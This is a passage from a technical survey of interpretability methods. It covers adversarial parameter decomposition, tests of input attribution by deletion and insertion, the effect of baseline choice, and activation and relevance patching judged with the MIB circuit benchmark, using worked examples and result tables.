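The extra layer is an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. It tests for feature splitting, because a method could divide the matrix into one piece per feature. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the two-dimensional version but used only two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two.

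A harder network computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Both methods found one component per function in the matrix that leads into the neurons. For the matrix that leads out, APD found about 100 components, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together and amounted to one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues consider APD's answer wrong and blame a poor choice of k. But they also say they were originally unsure of the right answer, so this matrix doesn't test the methods against a known answer.

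SPD also handled versions of this network with the neurons spread over two and three layers, while APD struggled beyond two. The results varied with the random seed. Braun and colleagues also tested APD on a network whose weights they wrote by hand, which gives the most certain ground truth. They show one result picked from many runs, and even in that one, APD put some weights in the wrong component.

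### An adversary chooses the ablations

Random masks can miss a flaw that a deliberately chosen mask would expose. Suppose a split adds 100 unneeded components of +0.1 and 100 of −0.1 to the weight of 3. Under random masks, these components nearly cancel, and the total typically stays within about 0.4 of 3. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones raises the total to 13.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary to SPD to give adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The adversary is an optimiser that chooses r for every subcomponent to make the masked model's next-token probabilities differ as much as possible from the original's. It can't mask a subcomponent with an importance of 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep the two models' probabilities close under the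 worst masks the adversary finds.

Training with the adversary is meant to rule out a split that works like a lookup table, with a made-up component for every training example and one more to make the components sum to the original weights. Such a split reproduces every output but has nothing to do with how the network works. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a split without the adversary, they could then find masks that made the output worse than random.

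An unlimited adversary would make the test too strict, because it could make a good split fail. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, like the components of ±0.1, and the adversary could keep only the noise of one sign. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so it can't exploit the noise on one particular text.

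VPD also penalises each subcomponent by an amount that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often it is important across inputs. Without this penalty, a single rank-one matrix could combine two unrelated computations that rarely occur together.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, splitting all its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token. The last column below shows how far through its own training the original model had the same prediction loss.

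| Weights used | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed ones alone | 2.94 | 12% |

The model predicts better with random amounts of the "unneeded" subcomponents than without them, so they still contribute. Removing some combinations of them also changes the model's predictions. The adversary produced a divergence from the original probabilities of 0.83 with 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 with 80 and 40.22 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but don't know how robust a good split should be.

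Even so, adversarial masks can correct a misleading circuit test. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that write the second layer's attention output at that position lowers this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same subcomponents from a circuit they had found for this prediction. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the probability stayed at about 1, as if that attention layer didn't matter. When they applied adversarial masks to everything outside the circuit instead, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

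VPD can also split attention layers into parts that don't correspond to individual heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to the preceding tokens in several heads, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention. However, Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient attribution to connect subcomponents into a circuit, and this method still underestimates effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

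### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with learned features, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the needed VPD subcomponents. VPD increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But the transcoders had been trained to imitate each layer's activations, while VPD had been trained on the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared.

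It did hold up better when conditions changed. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from the transcoders below it. The table shows the increase in loss, with the best result for transcoders tested under the condition they trained on.

| Method | Same condition as in training | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
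| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing each MLP. But VPD's masks expose it to patterns like those in both conditions during training, so transcoders trained on a mixture of the two would be a fairer baseline. VPD's settings also imply about 13 billion training tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

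The evidence on feature splitting is mixed. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times the standard number available, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split features just because it has room. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that 57 percent of the parts of a small transcoder decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent for VPD. But VPD's figure would be low even with splitting if separate runs found different subcomponents, which they largely do. Between runs with different random seeds, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for VPD and 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Transcoders trained on the final output were no more consistent than VPD.

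The subcomponents seem about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. A language model was about equally good for both at picking out the one text in a set that did not activate a given subcomponent or feature. This result depends on ignoring importances below 0.1.

Editing the weights directly worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one subcomponent so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit had more side effects than fine-tuning a small add-on matrix on 947 examples. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere.

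### Cost and settings

The largest model in these three papers has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the method takes a lot of compute even at that size. The network that predicts importance has eight layers and, going by its listed dimensions, about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

Applying VPD to a new model usually means adjusting six settings. The penalty on importance and the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary typically take the most work. If the penalty is too high, the split no longer reproduces the model, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents count as needed. How well the needed subcomponents alone reproduce the model is a poor guide to these settings, because Bushnaq and colleagues found that a split can score almost perfectly on that measure if training includes it. They recommend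 tracking the loss under newly optimised adversarial masks together with the number of subcomponents in use. This loss depends strongly on the number of optimisation steps, so a paper should report the number of steps with the loss.

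## Testing input attributions by removing inputs

If an attribution ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output more than removing others. Most tests of input scores use this idea, including those cited earlier for LRP, DePass and PRCA. Its weakness is that an input can't simply be removed, because a network always needs some value for every input.

### From a ranking to a curve

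The basic test is called pixel flipping, or deletion:

1. Rank the inputs by their scores.
2. Overwrite the highest-ranked input, or group of inputs, with a replacement value.
3. Run the model again and record the output being explained.
4. Continue down the ranking, plot the output against the share of inputs removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A low area is good because it means the output fell early. Many researchers also remove the inputs in the opposite order, where a high area is good, and report the difference between the two areas.

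In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the test from single pixels to regions. They filled squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, stopped after 100 squares (15.7 percent of the image), and repeated this ten times to average out the randomness. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, the class score fell fastest when they replaced regions in the order LRP ranked them. Ranking by the size of the gradient did worse than a random order on one dataset. They reported the area over the curve, for which higher is better. Readers have to check whether a paper uses this or the area under the curve, for which lower is better.

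Papers also differ in how they rank pixels. *MambaLIFT* (2026) sums each pixel's scores over the three colour channels and ranks by absolute size, while *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) keeps the sign. A pixel with strong evidence against the class therefore comes early in the first ranking and last in the second. Removing it early usually raises the output, which worsens the area even if the score was correct.

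An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the top-ranked ones first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If both tests use the same replacement, insertion produces the same altered inputs as removing the lowest-ranked ones first, but in reverse order. However, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the common practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Chormai and colleagues chose deletion because they filled each gap from the surrounding pixels, which is easier while most of the image remains.

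### The test on the small network

The small network computes y = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 8 at the input (3, 1). With a replacement value of 0, removing x₁ first gives outputs of 8, 1 and 0. Removing x₂ first gives 8, 9 and 0. The area adds up the average height of each step times its width w:

Area = Σ w · (previous output + new output) / 2

Each step removes half the inputs, so the first order has an area of ½ · 4.5 + ½ · 0.5 = 2.5 and the second has 6.5. The test therefore favours ranking x₁ first.

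The preprint by Chormai and colleagues has a minus sign where this formula has a plus. The minus is probably a misprint, because with equal steps it would make the intermediate outputs cancel and give every ranking the same score. In the small network, both orders would score 2.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and single-input removal all rank x₁ first, so all four get an area of 2.5. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish scores of (9, −1) from scores of (8, 0).

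Testing the sizes of the scores requires comparing the fall in output with the sum of the removed scores. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* includes a test that removes 100 random subsets, each with about 5 percent of the input values, and correlates these two quantities. In the small network, removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 7, −1 and 8 respectively. None of the four methods predicts all three numbers. Gradient times input and integrated gradients predict 9, −1 and 8, Shapley values predict 8, 0 and 8, and single-input removal predicts 7, −1 and 6. A correlation would still not detect an error of scale, since doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

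### Removing text

For text, researchers often measure two points instead of a whole curve. Sarpong and Commey define them as follows, crediting the names to DeYoung and colleagues:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k tokens)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If k is 1 and the replacement is 0, ranking x₁ first in the small network gives a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of −1. The sufficiency is negative because the output is higher with x₁ alone than with both inputs.

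Removing whole words can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. A "soft" version of the two measures keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out a bias in this version. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 2.4 tokens on average and the second 0.9, so the first will usually look better on sufficiency. Their correction raises each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen value, then repeats the test for a range of values.

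With this correction, no method was best on sufficiency for Llama and Mistral models. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the altered texts more natural, because Huang and Chan's formula still either leaves each token in a sample intact or sets it to zero.

They also propose running the test twice, once normally and once with the attention weights frozen at their original values. The frozen version should suit methods that freeze attention themselves, such as DePass or LRP with the AH rule, so a good result there is little evidence that a method captures effects on where heads attend.

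For models that take both images and text, which attribution method does better can depend on which inputs are ranked together. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on visual reasoning questions, keeping the model's written response fixed and measuring how likely it remained. On the MMStar benchmark, AttnLRP did better than FlashTrace, which traces credit through reasoning tokens, when the methods ranked only image patches (insertion areas of 0.563 and 0.555). FlashTrace did better when they ranked patches and words together (0.554 against 0.529). The order reversed in the same way for deletion areas.

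### How the replacement changes the result

If the replacement value in the small network is 3 instead of 0, removing x₁ changes nothing, because x₁ is already 3. Removing x₂ lowers the output from 8 to 6. The effects of removing each input alone change from (7, −1) to (0, 2), and the better ranking reverses:

| Removed first | Outputs, replacement 0 | Area | Outputs, replacement 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
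| x₁ | 8, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 8, 8, 6 | 7.5 |
| x₂ | 8, 9, 0 | 6.5 | 8, 6, 6 | 6.5 |

Both results are correct. The first test compares the input with (0, 0) and the second with (3, 3), and an attribution does best when its reference value matches the replacement value. Integrated gradients gives (9, −1) with a reference of zero, which scores best on the first test, and (0, 2) with a reference of 3, which scores best on the second.

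In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement (the "baseline") matters for image classifiers. They ran deletion with more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet50 classifier, then changed only the replacement. Their 11 replacements included black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and a scrambled frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement to another, and was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

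Insertion gave more stable rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more trustworthy. They measured how unusual each altered image was by how far its features in the network were from those of the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, whereas 80 percent of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it may mainly give high scores to methods that quickly restore something the network can process normally.

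They also offer proofs for linear models, where replacing input i with r lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r). With r = 0, the best ranking orders inputs by wᵢxᵢ, as gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion do. For a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each input, they conclude that the best ranking orders inputs by weight alone, from largest to smallest. That order should be reversed. The noise raises an input by ½ on average, so changing the input with the largest positive weight raises the output most, and the ranking that minimises the area starts with the smallest weight. Their broader point still holds, since the best ranking depends on the replacement.

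Researchers disagree about whether a better summary score solves the problem. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, agree that ordinary pixel flipping gives contradictory rankings. They propose subtracting the area for removing the most relevant inputs first from the area for removing the least relevant first, and report consistent rankings across 40 replacement strategies. Picard and colleagues tried the same score with 12 methods and 10 replacements and found that the rankings still changed. They suggest that the earlier study left out replacements that remove a lot of information.

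The small network supports Picard and colleagues on the principle. When x₁ is ranked first, the difference between the areas is 6.5 − 2.5 = 4 if removed inputs are replaced with 0, but 6.5 − 7.5 = −1 if they are replaced with 3. Subtracting the areas may cancel some of the effect of strange images, but it can't ensure that comparisons using different replacement values give the same result.

Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each model. An optimiser adjusts the image to bring the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the image's frequency spectrum the same as an average photograph's. For the same degree of strangeness, this image removed more information than the usual replacements. That is useful, but they judged it on those two properties and had no correct ranking to check it against. An analyst who wants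 to know what would happen if an object were absent may also need a different replacement.

Some researchers use several replacements. *MambaLIFT* fixed the average colour as its main replacement in advance and repeated the test with a blurred image. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. But averaging can hide the fact that different replacements favour different rankings. Over the two tests in the table, ranking x₁ first has an average area of 5 and ranking x₂ first has 6.5, so ranking x₁ first appears better overall. Separate results for each replacement would show that the tests disagree.

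### Methods fitted to the test

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce rankings with a high insertion area. At each training step, they draw a random number k, keep only the k top-ranked pixels, and adjust the second network so that the classifier's output stays close to the original. On average, the resulting rankings scored higher than those of the other methods they tried. The method is useful for finding small sets of pixels that preserve a prediction, but its high insertion area is weak evidence of faithfulness because the method was trained to achieve it.

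There may be no ranking that is best at every point on the curve. Suppose inputs a, b and c are each 1, zero stands for absence, and the output is the larger of c and 3ab. The best single input to keep is c, but the best pair is a and b. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area finds the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one, but this example doesn't meet that condition.

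A method can also include a step that resembles the test, even if it isn't trained on the test. Yuan and colleagues set the balance between image and text scores by masking each kind of input and measuring how much less likely the response becomes. Their joint insertion and deletion tests measure nearly the same quantity, so part of their method's lead in those tests may come from this step. The step can't explain the method's lead on image patches alone, because it doesn't change the order of scores within each kind of input.

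*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises attribution maps for the insertion curve, then examines the hidden computation that produces the score. A high area under this curve shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output along that path of replacements, but the network may process the altered images differently from the original.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Blacking out a patch of an image may lower the class score because the patch held evidence for the class, or because the network was never trained on images with black squares. Even replacing the whole image may not produce a neutral input. Picard and colleagues found that ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most of their replacement images.

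This problem is separate from the choice of comparison. The small network's rankings reverse even though its formula applies equally to every input. Making the altered inputs more natural can therefore fix this problem, but not the disagreement caused by the choice of comparison.

One way to avoid unnatural replacements is to fill the gap with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does this with an image generator and uses removal in random order as the control. Established attribution methods beat the random order by a wider margin than in tests with simpler replacements, especially on VGG and a binary classifier. On a vision transformer, the results matched those for blurring and average colour, which suggests that transformers are less sensitive to unnatural replacements.

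A wider margin over random doesn't prove that the good methods are ranked correctly. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, but when the snow is removed, the generator fills the gap with more snow, so the output hardly changes and the attribution fails the test. In another example, random pixels and a structured selection led to almost the same reconstructed image, and so to the same deletion score.

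Hooker and colleagues proposed another approach in 2019, called remove and retrain (ROAR). For each attribution method, the analyst removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels removed, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that those pixels held useful information than it would be without retraining.

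But ROAR tests a new network instead of the one the attribution explains. If two inputs always have the same value and the original network uses only the first, a correct attribution gives the first all the credit. When the first is removed, the new network can learn to use the second, so accuracy doesn't fall. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. For example, if a method outlines every bird, the new network can learn to recognise the outline. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because each method and each share of removed pixels requires a new network. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that removal tests in general can take too much computation to be practical and that different tests rank the methods differently.

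An alternative is to train the original model with missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore tokens that have been replaced by a special mask token. The masked share of each block of training text ranges from none to all. Masking a token to test an attribution therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on, whereas an ordinary language model has no trained value for "absent".

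Madsen and colleagues list two requirements for faithful scores. The altered inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on, and the scores must predict the effect of the alteration. Masked training meets the first requirement but doesn't guarantee the second. They calculate their input scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the reference value. Only the two ends of the integration path are states the model was trained on, although they describe the whole path that way. A point halfway between the mask's vector and a word's vector doesn't occur in training. Fully masking tokens and comparing the measured changes with the scores would avoid this problem.

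The model also learns to infer masked words from the rest of the text, so masking a word that the context implies may change the output little, even if the model used that word when it was present. The test then measures what a word adds to its context, similar to the version of Shapley values that averages over data agreeing with the visible inputs. Testing an existing model this way also requires training it further, which changes the model to be explained.

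### Tests with a known answer

Artificial images allow attributions to be tested without replacement values. CLEVR-XAI pairs questions about pictures of simple solids, such as what colour a particular cube is, with masks of the pixels that belong to the relevant object. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes two measures that use such masks. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total relevance that falls inside the mask. If the mask contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it.

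Suppose an image has four pixels with scores of 5, 1, 3 and 1, and the first two belong to the object. The mass accuracy is 6/10 and the rank accuracy is 1/2. If the last score were −4, the mass accuracy would be 6/5, so the analyst has to decide how to handle negative scores before comparing methods.

The mask shows where the information for the answer is, but not how the network used it. To find "the cube left of the sphere", a network has to use the sphere as well as the cube. Sixt and Landgraf also found, with a similar network, that a map can mark the right object but hardly change when it is computed for a different answer. A good score on CLEVR-XAI should therefore come with a second map, computed for a wrong answer.

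*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead introduces a set of artificial birds with parts that can be removed cleanly. Removing a beak leaves a complete picture of a bird without one, rather than a black patch. The change in the network's output measures each part's importance, which the explanation should match. Unlike a mask, this measure depends on what the network does.

Measuring a part's importance by removing it can understate how much the network uses that part. If a bird's beak and feet are each enough to identify it, removing only one changes the network's output little, even though the network may use both. Part scores also can't show whether the network relied on a beak's colour or its shape.

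Failure on these images is good evidence that a method is flawed, because few other things could explain it. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on a network trained on photographs, where objects overlap, backgrounds carry information and the same evidence often appears in several places. A feature planted or discovered in such a network provides a more realistic test. For example, VGG16 uses watermarks as evidence for "carton", so the correct attribution is partly known, but only for that feature.

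### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check based on this in 2018. As Picard and colleagues describe it, the check replaces the network's weights with random values in stages and compares the attributions before and after. A related version trains the network on random labels. A method whose attributions stay the same is probably showing the structure of the image, such as its edges, rather than the reasons for the prediction.

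Guided backpropagation, the gradient variant mentioned earlier, failed this check. So did LRP with positive-only rules, because their repeated averaging hides changes in the layers above. In the earlier small-network example, changing the output weights reversed the ranking under the 0 rule but not under the positive-only rule. Rules that let negative relevance through the upper layers are less prone to this failure, so a result for one LRP rule does not apply to LRP as a whole.

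Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in 2023 that the check is a poor way to rank methods because it favors noisy maps, which change a great deal whenever anything in the network changes. In the extreme case, a method that drew new random scores every time would produce two uncorrelated maps and pass perfectly, although its scores would contain no information about the network. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they have an advantage on the check over smoother methods that do better in removal tests.

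Their second objection is that the check usually randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers still respond to the image as before. Neurons there that were strongly active stay strongly active. In the small network, for example, h₂ is twice as active as h₁ whatever the output weights are. Such neurons are likely to have a large influence on the output even through random weights, so a correct explanation of the partly randomised network should resemble the original explanation to some extent.

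The reply implies that a larger change in the map isn't a better result. A map still fails the check if it stays the same after every layer's weights are randomized, or if it doesn't depend on which class the analyst is explaining. Running a random attribution through the same check shows how high a meaningless method can score, and a removal test on the trained network can show that such a method is meaningless.

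## Testing scores for heads, neurons and edges by intervention

An analyst can test scores for heads, neurons and the connections between them much as they would test scores for inputs, by changing a highly ranked part and measuring how the output changes. Realistic replacement values are easier to find inside the network than for inputs, because the analyst can run the model on a second prompt and use the activations from that run. The main difficulty is the amount of computation, since an exact test needs a separate run of the model for every part.

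### Activation patching and other ablations

To patch an activation, the analyst runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt, and lets the rest of the model run. The effect is the resulting change in a metric m, averaged over many pairs of prompts. This metric is usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

Other ablations use different replacement values. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset. Optimal ablation uses a learned constant, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) finds by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent to harm task performance as little as possible. Any remaining damage should then come from missing information rather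 than an odd replacement value.

The choice of replacement affects which units seem to matter. In the small network from the first section, y = 2h₁ + h₂, and the input (3, 1) gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 4 and y = 8. If the counterfactual input is (1, 3), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is still 4.

| Replacement | Change in y from h₁ | Change in y from h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −4 |
| Mean of the two inputs | −2 | 0 |
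| Counterfactual | −4 | 0 |

h₂ supplies half the output, but it has the same value for both inputs, so it can't explain why their outputs differ. Zero ablation measures a unit's whole contribution, while counterfactual patching measures its contribution to the difference between two prompts.

The counterfactual prompt therefore partly defines the task. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a prompt might introduce Nick and John and end with "Nick offered a nail to", so the right answer is "John". For their tests of circuits, Mueller and colleagues replace the second "Nick" with "Bob", which leaves no correct answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swap the subject and the indirect object, which makes the other name correct. Both call the task IOI, but a head could score highly with one counterfactual and not with the other.

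### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates these effects without patching anything. Let a be a unit's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the counterfactual one. A first-order expansion around a gives

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The last term is the estimated effect of the patch. Two forward passes give a and a′, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every unit. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that this is the same method as gradient times input, with the counterfactual activation as the reference value.

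The same approach works for edges. An edge carries the output of a unit u through the residual stream to the input of a later unit v, and patching it changes only what v receives from u. Its score is

(a_u − a_u′) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u is the output of u and a_v is the input of v. Mueller and colleagues subtract in this order so that a positive score means the edge supports the right answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues subtract the other way round, so an analyst who compares scores from the two programs has to flip one set of signs.

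The estimate is inaccurate when the function bends between a and a′. For the flattened function from the first section, changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1. Attribution patching predicts no change because it uses the gradient at 2, while using the gradient at the counterfactual value, 0, would predict a fall of 2.

Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two prompts and gives the correct answer here. One variant moves the activations of a single layer from a′ to a, and repeats this for every layer. Another moves the input embeddings and lets the network compute all the other activations. With five points and 32 layers, the layer-by-layer variant takes 160 runs and the embedding variant takes five.

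The embedding variant multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. Strictly, it should multiply the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step, which gives the conductance of Dhamdhere and colleagues. In tests by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, the two formulas had almost the same average score, though they differed on some tasks. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction for these errors.

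### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching (RelP) in August 2025. It replaces the gradient with the coefficient ρ that LRP would pass back to the unit, which is the unit's relevance divided by its activation:

(a′ − a) · ρ

An analyst can calculate ρ as a modified gradient (see the section on relevance rules for transformers), so RelP takes about as much compute as attribution patching.

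To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of IOI prompts and patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight language models. They then correlated the measured effects with each method's estimates. The table gives the results for four of the models, with attribution patching first in each cell and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
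|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, for which attribution patching was already accurate. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, but it was still more accurate than attribution patching there.

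A few large effects can dominate this kind of correlation. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is particularly unreliable for the first MLP, which works almost like a second embedding layer. A bad estimate for that layer could largely explain why the correlation is only 0.195, so this result doesn't show that attribution patching was wrong about most MLPs.

The published rules for RelP include freezing the attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze them in these tests. The correlations are therefore evidence for the other rules but not for the attention rule.

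They also compared RelP with ten-step integrated gradients on sparse feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used 300 prompts to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. The two methods' circuits of SAE features were about equally faithful, though RelP needed only one backward pass. RelP did better on circuits of neurons, and on feature circuits without the SAE errors from attention and MLP layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that RelP slightly improved circuits of SAE features for MLP outputs but not for the residual stream.

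### Scoring a ranking by the circuits it produces

Even when scores agree with the effects of single patches, the top-ranked edges may not be able to do the task together. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, directly tests whether they can. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do. The final test prompts are hidden, and researchers submit their scores or circuits to a public leaderboard.

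To test a circuit C, the benchmark patches every edge outside it with counterfactual activations. The faithfulness ratio is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge patched. A ratio of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the full model. The ratio can exceed 1, because leaving out edges that work against the right answer raises the logit difference.

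*MechRL* (2026) uses a different ratio, based on how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens diverge from the full model's. A divergence can't be negative, so a circuit can't score above 1 by being more confident than the model.

MIB measures f for circuits that contain between 0.1 and 50 percent of the edges, as well as for the full model, and plots it against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. For example, suppose a ranking produces these circuits:

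| Share of edges | Faithfulness ratio | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The trapezoid rule multiplies the average height of each interval by its width:

CPR = 0.1 · 0.25 + 0.4 · 0.85 + 0.5 · 1.1 = 0.915

CMD = 0.1 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.35 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.265

If the third ratio were 1 instead of 1.2, CPR would fall to 0.825 and CMD to 0.175. The overshoot therefore improves CPR by 0.09 and worsens CMD by the same amount. (Straight lines between the points would cross 1 between the second and third circuits, and the exact area between those lines and 1 is about 0.208. The rule gives 0.265 because it uses only the sampled distances.)

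Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 20 to 100 percent of the edges span four fifths of the total width, while those with less than 1 percent span a hundredth, so finding an excellent tiny circuit barely improves a method's score.

This also explains the scores of random rankings. A random half of the edges usually recovers almost nothing, but the full model always has a ratio of 1. The last interval then adds about 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 to CPR, so a random ranking usually gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

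Mueller and colleagues build separate circuits for the two measures. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores, which include edges that oppose the answer. One set of circuits usually can't do well on both, because CMD can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, integrated gradients over the inputs had a CPR of 1.85 with the first set of circuits and a CMD of 0.03 with the second. The first set must have a CMD of at least 0.85, which is worse than random.

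### Results against random circuits

The first three columns of the table give CMD, where lower is better. The last column gives the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one, so higher is better. It comes from a six-layer transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. They followed the method of InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers built for this kind of test.

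| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

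Information flow routes is the only method here, apart from the random control, that uses no counterfactual prompt and no gradient. It gives an edge a high score if the output vector of u is close to the input vector of v. With ‖·‖ as the sum of absolute entries, the score before normalisation is

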